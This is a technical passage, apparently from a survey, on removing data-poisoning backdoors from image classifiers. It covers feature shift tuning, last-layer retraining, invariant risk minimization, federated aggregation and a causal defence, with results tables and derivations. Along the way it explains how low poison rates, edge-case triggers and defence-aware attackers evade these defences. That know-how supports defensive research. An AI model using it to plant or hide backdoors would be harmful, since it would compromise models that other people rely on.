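*Linear probing* also trains only the last layer, but usually without re-initializing it. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin et al., 2023), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, tested it on ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. The attacks were BadNets, Blend, SSBA (a faint trigger that differs between images) and a clean-label attack called label-consistent. At poison rates of 10% or more, linear probing on clean data brought every attack's success rate below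 5% and lowered clean accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. It also did better than fine-tuning the whole network.

Retraining only the last layer had no effect at low poison rates. The table gives attack success rates at 1% poison, followed by averages over 1% and 0.5%. The last two columns show results for re-initializing the last layer and then training either the whole network or everything except that layer.

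| Attack | No defence | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | New last layer, all layers trained | New last layer kept frozen, rest trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% | 3.2% |
| Blend | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 61.2% | 8.5% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 21.0% | 5.6% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 100.0% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 65.0% |
| *Average, 1% and 0.5% poison* | 89.9% | 90.9% | 74.4% | 52.6% | 15.1% |
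| *Average clean accuracy* | 94.7% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 93.6% | 91.8% |

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to *feature entanglement*. They plotted the features of test images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a technique that tries to keep similar points close together. In a network trained with 10% Blend poison, triggered images formed a separate group from real images of the target class. At 1% poison, the two groups were mixed. When they are mixed, a last layer that assigns the real images to the target class will also assign many of the triggered images to it.

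The plots are fairly weak evidence by themselves, since they show one attack and t-SNE can distort distances, but the tuning results support the same conclusion. Freezing a random last layer to force the features to change reduced the average attack success rate from 89.9% to 15.1%, and the triggered images separated from the target class in the plot for Blend.

The two-feature example explains why retraining fails at low poisoning rates, but not why it succeeds at high ones. A trigger feature that is always zero on clean images should keep its old weight regardless of how much of the training data was poisoned. Real features are probably never exactly zero on all clean images. Min and colleagues used large learning rates for linear probing, so even small activations might have been enough to change the weights.

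Qin and colleagues' comparison also leaves out a new last layer on a frozen feature extractor, the combination closest to DFR. Their results suggest that this combination would do better than linear probing at 1% poison but would not reliably remove the backdoor.

Earlier results for fine-tuning were more encouraging. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, poisoned about 1% of CIFAR-10 and 2% of a flower dataset. A few epochs of fine-tuning on clean images made most of the backdoors ineffective, though attacks on one architecture, NasNet, still succeeded almost 20% of the time when the trigger was a black square. Their clean set was 19% of the data (about 9,500 images for CIFAR-10), whereas Min and colleagues used 2% (1,000 images). This difference in size may explain much of the disagreement, but the networks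 and triggers also differed.

### Feature shift tuning

Freezing a random last layer lowered clean accuracy by almost three points, because the rest of the network had to fit its features to arbitrary weights. *Feature shift tuning* (FST), the method that Min and colleagues propose, also re-initializes the last layer but lets it train. It solves

$$\min_{\theta,w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),y)\big] + \alpha\,\langle w, w^{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad \text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \lVert w^{\text{ori}}\rVert_2$$

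Here φ is the feature extractor with parameters θ, *w* is the new last layer, and $w^{\text{ori}}$ is the old, backdoored one. The average is over the clean set. The inner product ⟨*w*, $w^{\text{ori}}$⟩ is large when the new weights point in the same direction as the old ones, so minimizing it turns the new weights away from that direction. If the length of *w* were not constrained, the penalty could fall without limit and dominate the loss.

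An extreme version of the two-feature example shows how this can help. Suppose that the penalty completely reverses the old weights, from 3 and 8 to −3 and −8. The feature extractor must then reverse the bird feature to keep classifying clean birds correctly, but clean images don't require it to reverse the trigger feature. If the trigger feature stays the same, a landbird with a square scores −3 − 8 = −11, and the trigger now counts against the target label. In a real network, the reversal is only partial, and both features depend on the same earlier layers, so changing one may also change the other.

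The method worked very well in practice. The averages for each dataset cover 9 to 19 combinations of attack and poison rate, with poison rates of 5% or less. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs. "New layer" means re-initializing the last layer and training the whole network without the penalty.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | New layer | FST | Clean accuracy, no defence | New layer | FST |
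|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 43.9% | 0.5% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| GTSRB | 82.1% | 67.0% | 0.4% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 95.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 79.7% |

The penalty made a large difference for the ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but added little for the pretrained transformer used on the other two datasets. Clean accuracy on those two datasets fell by about five points with or without the penalty, so most of that drop must come from re-initializing and fine-tuning a large pretrained model on little data.

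FST was less reliable on VGG19, whose classifier has more than one layer. Applying the penalty only to the last of these layers failed to remove the backdoors. Applying it to all of them reduced the average attack success rate to 6.2%, but one attack, which used a striped trigger and a 1% poisoning rate, still succeeded 18.3% of the time. A defender therefore has to decide how many layers to treat as "the last layer", and could not detect a bad choice from the repaired model's clean accuracy.

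The defence is not very sensitive to the strength of the penalty, α. On CIFAR-10, the success rates of the BadNets and Blend attacks fell below 5% as α rose from 0 to 0.1, and stayed low at higher values with a small loss of clean accuracy. The researchers used 0.2 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for GTSRB and 0.001 for the pretrained transformer.

Min and colleagues also tested FST against Adaptive-Blend, an attack that deliberately mixes triggered and clean features by using 0.3% poisoned samples and as many cover samples. FST lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 83.0% to 1.4%. This is good evidence that FST can handle entangled features, but weaker evidence that it can stop an attacker who knows the defence, because Adaptive-Blend was designed to evade methods that look for separate clusters. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024)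 found that an attacker can often reactivate a backdoor after a defence has apparently removed it, and suggests that re-initialized layers make FST more resistant.

### What the clean set must contain

All these repairs need data that the defender can trust, though the amount can be small. On CIFAR-10, FST kept the overall attack success rate below 2% with only 50 clean images. For CIFAR-100, Min and colleagues set aside 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images, because a smaller set would have hurt accuracy. Being certain that the images are clean is harder, and they acknowledge that it may not be feasible. Liu and colleagues designed their product-of-experts defence for a defender without any clean data.

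The two-feature example gives a rough idea of what happens if some poison gets into the clean set. This is a derivation, and it assumes that the trigger and bird features don't overlap. Let a share *r* of the set consist of landbirds with squares and the label "waterbird", and let the penalty be λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero shows that a newly trained last layer classifies triggered landbirds as waterbirds whenever

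$$\lambda < \frac{r}{2\ln\frac{1-2r}{r}}$$

At *r* = 1%, or 10 poisoned images in a set of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.0011. With a weaker penalty, the new layer relearns the backdoor. At *r* = 0.1%, or one poisoned image, the threshold drops to about 0.00007, so even a mild penalty can prevent this. A defender can't use these thresholds to choose the penalty without knowing how much of the set is poisoned.

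A reweighting set taken from the poisoned training data is therefore unsuitable, although DFR allows such a set for natural shortcuts. Group balancing would make the problem worse by raising the share of falsely labelled landbirds, to about 11% of the set on poisoned Waterbirds. They gain weight in group-robust training for the same reason. Automatic feature reweighting, the variant by Qiu and colleagues, retrains on held-out training data, so it doesn't provide a trusted set either.

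A clean set can also lack minority groups. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes DFR's reweighting set as a small dataset unaffected by spurious features. A set is unaffected by a trigger if none of its images contain it. Every photograph has a background, however, so a set is unaffected by backgrounds only if both kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds.

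Suppose the clean set contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The bird and background features always agree, so an ℓ2 penalty divides the weight between them. If the features are equally strong, a waterbird on land gets a score of zero, which favours neither class. If the background feature is twice as strong, it also gets twice the weight, so it has four times the influence of the bird and the classifier gets the image wrong. The same retraining could therefore stop the network from relying on the white square but leave it relying on the background.

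Minority groups that are rare in the retraining data may be less of a problem than groups that are missing from it. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* notes that retraining can help the worst group even when the held-out set is an unbalanced sample of the training data. The paper tested one explanation, based on how features cluster late in training, but its experiments did not support it. The FST experiments measured average clean accuracy but not worst-group accuracy, so FST's effect on minority groups is unknown.

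### Removal methods since FST

Methods that re-initialize the last layer have become standard baselines. *PBP* (2024), which proposes a way to repair backdoored malware classifiers, lists linear probing and Min and colleagues' two simpler variants among the alternatives to its method.

A newer approach tries to reconstruct what the trigger does to the features and then trains against it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest shift *s* that, when added to the features of any clean image, makes the network predict class *k*:

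$$s_k^* = \arg\min_{s}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(s+\hat{x}_i)\ge 0 \;\text{ for all } j\neq k \text{ and all } i$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ contains the features of clean image *i*, and $w_k$ contains the last-layer weights for class *k*. The method calculates this shift for every class. If the shift for one class is unusually small, the method treats that class as the attacker's target, on the reasoning that a backdoor creates a short route into the target class. It then fine-tunes the network to give clean images their original labels both with and without the shift.

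In the two-feature example, the smallest shift that brings a landbird to the boundary changes the bird feature by 0.12 and the trigger feature by 0.33. The trigger feature changes more because the backdoored layer gives it so much weight. The shifted features therefore act as counterexamples, which the defender can make without knowing what the trigger looks like. The trigger-invariant unlearning method from 2026 instead inserts triggers into the images.

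Iwahana and colleagues report that their method suppresses backdoors better than existing methods on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet, with high clean accuracy. The method assumes that a trigger shifts the features of different images in a similar way and only by a small amount, and an attacker might try to design a trigger that violates this assumption. The target class should also be difficult to find in a two-class task such as Waterbirds, because there is no group of normal shifts to compare an abnormal one with.

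It is uncertain how far such results carry over to realistic attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since 2018. Almost 60% of the defences act on finished models. More than 73% of the evaluations used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, a much harder dataset. Most papers tested only dirty-label attacks, and very few tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Papers often did not report how a defence affects a model without a backdoor, which matters when the defender cannot tell whether a model has one.

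The review also included more than 3,000 experiments of its own, with five attacks and three datasets. Abad and colleagues found that defences performed substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks. They treat access to a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in the field and make it in their own threat models.

By these standards, Min and colleagues' evaluation was broader than most. It included two clean-label attacks, several network architectures and poison rates down to 0.15%. But it used small images, and every repair started from clean data.

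## Invariance across environments

Repairing a finished model requires clean data, which a defender may not have. Invariance methods instead require knowing which source each training example came from. A correlation that is strong in photographs from one country and weaker in those from another is probably spurious. Whether this helps against a planted trigger depends on what the method compares between sources.

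### One classifier for every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a network that distinguishes cows from camels. An *environment* is a part of the training data collected under one set of conditions, such as in one country. In the first environment, 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, and in the second, 90% do. Green backgrounds are correlated with cows in both environments, but the strength of the correlation varies, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in every environment.

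*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for features Φ on which a single classifier *w* is the best possible one in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for all } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment *e*. For the usual losses, the constraint requires the expected label for a given feature value to be the same in every environment where that value occurs.

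The constraint is hard to optimize, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2$$

In this version, Φ is the whole network and *w* is a dummy factor that multiplies its score. If scaling all the scores slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient with respect to *w* is not zero there, which adds a penalty to the training objective.

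Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that camels stand in deserts as often as cows stand in pastures. A network that uses only the background would be right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Its best prediction on the combined data is "cow" on green with a probability of 85%, which is a score of 1.73. The gradient is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. These cancel in the combined data, so ordinary training leaves the network unchanged, but IRM squares them before adding them. A network that recognises the animal almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero in both environments.

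Group DRO might not find such a network. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, minimizing the highest loss across environments gives a solution that ordinary training could also reach if the environments were weighted suitably. In their example, a model trained with any such weighting still relies on the unstable feature.

*Risk extrapolation*, an alternative by Krueger and colleagues, penalizes the variance of the losses:

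$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\beta\,\text{Var}_e\big(R^e(\Phi)\big)$$

The background network has a loss of about 0.51 in the first environment and 0.34 in the second, so it pays this penalty too.

### Why a trigger passes the test

Green pastures predict the label "cow" better in some environments than in others. By contrast, if every example with a backdoor trigger has the target label, the trigger predicts that label equally well wherever it occurs.

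The three environments below show what follows from this, by derivation rather than experiment. Each contains 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and some of the landbirds have a white square and the false label "waterbird". Environment A has 10 of these poisoned images and B has 50. Environment C has 10, as well as 10 landbirds with squares and correct labels.

| Share labelled "waterbird" | A | B | C |
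|---|---|---|---|
| All landbirds | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Landbirds without a square | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Landbirds with a square | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In both A and B, a backdoored network that classifies by the bird unless there is a square makes no training errors. The same classifier is therefore optimal in both, which satisfies IRM's constraint. A network that uses only the bird doesn't satisfy it, because its best prediction for an image of a landbird would be a 2% probability of "waterbird" in A and 10% in B, and no single classifier can give both.

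IRM therefore rules out the correct network and accepts the backdoored one. When the labels are false, different poison rates hurt the defender instead of exposing the attack. Risk extrapolation has the same problem. With a compromise probability of 6%, the bird-only network's loss is about 0.06 in A and 0.17 in B, while the backdoored network's loss is near zero in both.

Making one of the environments completely clean does not help. The constraint covers only feature values that occur in both environments, so it does not apply to squares that appear in just one. The bird-only network still violates it, because 2% of the landbirds in A are mislabelled and none in the clean environment are. If the poison rates are equal, the bird-only and backdoored networks both satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the backdoored one because its loss is lower. In a clean-label attack, both networks fit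 every environment perfectly, so IRM does not favour either.

With A and C as the environments, the backdoored network violates the constraint, because the square goes with the label "waterbird" 100% of the time in A but only 50% of the time in C. The bird-only network satisfies it, with a probability of 2% in both. Ordinary training on the combined data would still learn the backdoor, because 20 of the 30 landbirds with squares have the false label. In theory, ten correctly labelled images in one environment are therefore enough for IRM to improve on ordinary training.

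However, this result holds only if the share of false labels among landbirds is the same in both environments. If C had 20 poisoned images, the bird-only network would violate the constraint as well. The practical penalty is also weaker than the constraint. A network that gives landbirds with squares a score of exactly zero, which means a 50% probability of "waterbird", has no gradient on them, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero. Its average loss in A and C is about 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the bird-only network, so its penalized objective is lower. Adding the trigger to a landbird image would then change this network's output from a confident correct answer to a 50% probability for each class.

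The review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* proposes invariant feature learning as a backdoor defence because a trigger fits the definition of a spurious feature. The trigger predicts the target label in the poisoned data but should have no effect on the label in the real world. However, IRM cannot compare the training data with the world in which the model is later used, because it can compare only environments that it has training data from. The trigger's relationship with the label stays the same across those environments unless somebody supplies counterexamples.

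### Too few environments

IRM can fail even on natural shortcuts whose strength varies across environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a simple model with two kinds of features. *Invariant* features have the same relationship with the label in every environment, while *environmental* features have a relationship with the label that varies. The paper assumes unlimited data from each environment to rule out sampling noise.

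If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best classifier that uses only invariant features when there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features. Otherwise, its solution relies on environmental features, and a classifier that uses *only* environmental features can even have a lower training loss than the best invariant one. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect data such as images to have far more of these dimensions than environments. A defender who had counterexamples to the white square in one source would therefore still need enough sources to deal with backgrounds, lighting and everything else that varies. No number of sources would help against a standard trigger, because it behaves like an invariant feature.

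For the non-linear case, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that some classifiers come close to minimizing the IRM penalty and behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier on the training environments, but behave like an ordinary ERM classifier in environments that are different enough. If the environmental correlations are reversed there, accuracy falls to almost zero. The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not how often training finds them. The same results hold for risk extrapolation and several other alternatives to IRM.

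Tests on real images have been discouraging too. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) cites a careful comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which neither IRM nor other invariance methods consistently did better than ERM on new kinds of data.

### Guessing the environments

Most datasets come without environment labels. Creager and colleagues propose to infer them, in a method known as EIIL:

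1. Train a *reference model*, usually with ERM.
2. Keep this model fixed and divide the training examples between two environments so that the IRM penalty is as *large* as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

The second step is to find the division into environments that makes the reference model's features seem least stable. If the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the best division puts the examples that fit the shortcut in one environment and the counterexamples in the other. On Waterbirds, the first environment contained most of the landbirds pictured on land and waterbirds pictured on water, and the second contained most of the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy was 18% better than with ordinary training. Creager and colleagues note that the division may be less informative if the reference model uses a mixture of real and spurious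 features.

They also describe a simpler version of the second step. It sorts examples into bins by the reference model's prediction and then separates each bin by label. This version makes it easy to predict what should happen on poisoned data, but nobody appears to have tested that prediction.

If the reference model has learned the trigger, the poisoned images fall in a bin where practically every image has the target label. No matter how the method divides these images, 100% of each part has the target label, so the trigger looks perfectly stable.

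If the reference model has learned the background and missed the trigger, the outcome is worse. The exceptions then include the poisoned landbirds on land as well as the real waterbirds on land, as they do when a defender groups images by background. On Waterbirds with 1% poison, the second environment would contain 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 48 poisoned images, so 17% of it would be poison. Group DRO could then amplify the poison, as before. None of the landbirds in the first environment would have the label "waterbird", but 48 of the 232 in the second (21%) would. IRM would therefore penalise the network that uses only the bird, as with A and B.

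*ZIN* (2022) criticises two-stage methods of this kind because the division depends on the reference model and has no theoretical guarantee. It instead learns the division from *auxiliary information* about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It fits a separate classifier to each inferred environment and looks for the division where these classifiers improve most on the shared one. The paper derives conditions on the auxiliary information under which this identifies the invariant features, and shows that they are both necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting.

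So clever sorting cannot make up for missing information because, as with the cats in hats, the same images and labels could come from a situation in which the animal's shape is the stable feature or from one in which the background is.

Auxiliary information does not solve the problem for a standard backdoor either. Every triggered image has the target label, so no division of the data into environments can make the trigger's relationship with the label vary, whether the division comes from metadata, a reference model or a perfectly informed expert.

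### Updates that most sources agree on

Another kind of invariance depends on how widespread a pattern is, and a method can enforce it by keeping only those changes to the network that would help on most sources. This rule is stricter than IRM because a source without any triggered images, which has no bearing on the trigger under IRM, now counts against learning it, since the trigger doesn't help predict that source's labels.

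This suits federated learning, where the server knows which update came from which participant, or *client*. Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, combine the clients' updates in two steps. Let $g_{i,k}$ be the change that client *i* proposes for parameter *k*, and let *N* be the number of clients. The first step, an *AND-mask*, measures how far the clients agree on the direction of the change:

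$$a_k=\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{sign}(g_{i,k})\Big|$$

If $a_k$ is below a threshold τ, the server leaves that parameter unchanged. The second step replaces the ordinary average with a *trimmed mean*, which discards a share α of the values at each end before averaging the rest.

Each step covers a weakness of the other. Suppose that 4 of 20 clients are malicious. If they increase a weight that responds only to the trigger, and the other 16 leave it unchanged because they have no triggered images, agreement is 4/20 = 0.2, and a threshold of 0.6 blocks the change. But if all 16 honest clients propose a change of +1 and the 4 attackers propose −100, agreement is (16 − 4)/20 = 0.6, which meets the threshold, and an ordinary average would be −19.2. Discarding a quarter of the values at each end removes all four attackers' values and gives +1.

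Trimming alone fails for a different reason. Honest clients' updates are small, noisy, and mixed in sign on parameters that hardly matter to them. The middle of these values is close to zero, so a few attackers can shift it in their direction. Wang and colleagues call this a *flat loss landscape*, meaning that honest clients' losses hardly change as the parameter moves.

The loss landscape is flatter in the backdoor's direction when honest clients' data lacks counterexamples. In an *edge-case attack*, the attackers choose backdoor inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. Wang and colleagues gave such inputs a 0%, 15% or 30% chance of appearing in honest clients' data, and the honest loss was flattest in the backdoor's direction at 0%. Comparing whole updates doesn't expose the attackers either. In one test, a malicious update copied an honest one in all but 1,000 of about 11.7 million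 parameters. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.983, where 1 means the same direction, and the copying slowed the attack by only 3.85%.

The main experiments used edge-case attacks on images, tweets and a table of sender reputations for detecting phishing emails. Attackers controlled 20% of the clients, or 10% for the tweets, and took part throughout training. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate:

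| How the server combines updates | CIFAR-10 | Twitter | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 67.9% / 71.7% | 72.2% / 44.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| AND-mask only | 67.2% / 65.5% | 65.2% / 49.3% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean only | 68.7% / 51.2% | 72.8% / 64.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Both | 67.7% / 0.1% | 68.7% / 29.6% | 99.9% / 0.0% |
| *Ordinary average, no attack* | 71.8% / 0.0% | 73.1% / 9.5% | 99.9% / 0.0% |

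Neither step was enough alone, but together they almost eliminated the backdoor on two of the three datasets. On Twitter, the attack still succeeded about three times as often as it would without poisoning, and clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with the ordinary average. Wang and colleagues suggest that clients have less in common in sentiment analysis because sentiment depends on whole sentences rather than a few shared features.

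In a further test, attackers who knew which parameters had passed the mask concentrated their changes there. This raised the attack success rate only to 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 33.1% on Twitter. When these attackers also colluded, the rates were 4.9% and 33.5%.

The defence assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients. The accompanying theorem, which bounds the probability of moving towards the attackers' model, sets α to at least the attackers' share and τ to 1 − 2α. If attackers controlled 45% of the clients, τ could be at most 0.1, and the mask would block very little. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, attackers controlled at most 20% of the clients. The theorem doesn't directly cover these experiments, because they used an α of 0.25 and a τ of 0.2, whereas the theorem would set τ to 0.5 for that α.

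A change that helps only a few clients need not come from an attacker. If only a few clients had photographs of waterbirds on land, the mask would treat what the network could learn from those photographs much like a trigger. Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy, which would hardly reveal this effect. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that two related defences, one a form of trimming, greatly lowered worst-group accuracy. IRM does not favour the majority in this way, which is an advantage with natural shortcuts but also means that it does not reject a trigger for being rare.

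The approach also requires that the server know the sources and that attackers be confined to a minority of them. Someone training on images from the internet could treat each website as a client, but an attacker could place poisoned images on many sites.

### A causal defence without environments

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* names only three studies that treat backdoors as spurious correlations. One is the work by He and colleagues that led to the Z-defence. Another, *Front-door Adjustment for Backdoor Elimination*, introduces an intermediate variable between the input and the label. As the review describes them, none of the three compares training environments, so they do not test the proposal to use invariant learning. The review's list omits the product-of-experts defences and the tests of JTT and GEORGE on poisoned data, which also build on the link between backdoors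 and spurious correlations.

The third study, *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), uses a causal graph in which the attack *B* affects both the image *X*, by adding a trigger, and the label *Y*, by changing it. The attack is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that makes the image and the label correlate for reasons unrelated to what the image shows.

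The standard remedy in causal inference is the *backdoor adjustment* (the name has nothing to do with backdoor attacks):

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{B\in\{0,1\}}P(Y\mid X,B)\,P(B)$$

The formula averages over poisoned and clean data in fixed proportions, so that the image no longer indicates whether an attack took place. Zhang and colleagues cannot use it because the defender does not know which images are poisoned. Even a defender who knew could not apply it to an image with a white square, because the formula requires the probability of each label when there was no attack, and a standard poisoned dataset contains no clean images with the square.

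Their method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), instead tries to separate the two influences inside a pair of networks. The first network trains on the poisoned data with ordinary cross-entropy for about five epochs, after which its weights stay fixed. By then, its loss on poisoned images was close to zero in their experiments, while it had not yet converged on clean ones. The second network is the one to keep. Let *R* be the features just before the first network's last layer and *Z* the corresponding features of the second. The second network's objective is

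$$\min\;\beta\,I(Z;X)-I(Z;Y)+I(Z;R)$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The features should reveal little about the image beyond what is needed for the label, much about the label, and nothing about the first network's features.

None of these terms is easy to compute, so CBD replaces each one. For the first, it penalizes the squared length of *Z*. For the second, it uses a cross-entropy loss with the same weighting formula as Learning from Failure, which gives little weight to images that the first network already fits. For the third, it trains a small network, the *discriminator*, to tell real pairs of features, which come from the same image, from shuffled pairs, which combine features from different images. The second network learns to make the two kinds of pair indistinguishable, in which case *Z* and *R* are independent.

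With this weighting, the weights on poisoned images rise once the second network begins to learn the trigger. The discriminator addresses this weakness because it can detect that the second network's features have also started to resemble the first network's.

Complete independence is impossible if the first network has learned anything about the real task. Suppose two classes are equally common, the first network classifies 80% of each correctly, and the second classifies all of them correctly. The second network's features then determine the label, and the first network's features contain about 0.28 bits of information about it, so the two sets of features must share at least that much. The penalty therefore conflicts with the classification loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the first network may capture some of the real task and that independence may deprive the second network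 of useful information.

They tested CBD on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a subset of ImageNet against six attacks, including BadNets, Blend, Dynamic, WaNet and the clean-label attack SIG. They report that the average attack success rate fell to around 1%, with clean accuracy almost as high as that of networks trained on clean data. The defence needed no clean images and withstood an adaptive attack that used adversarial training to make the trigger stealthier, though this was the only adaptive attack they tried.

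These are strong results, but they do not show that causal reasoning identified the trigger. The causal graph gives a reason to separate the two influences, but the algorithm separates them by assuming that whatever a network learns in the first five epochs is the attack. If the first network missed a rare or slowly learned trigger, the weights would favour the poisoned images, and making *Z* independent of *R* would not remove the trigger, because *R* would not contain it. With clean data, or with a natural shortcut that is harder to learn than the task, the second network would have to avoid the task's own features.
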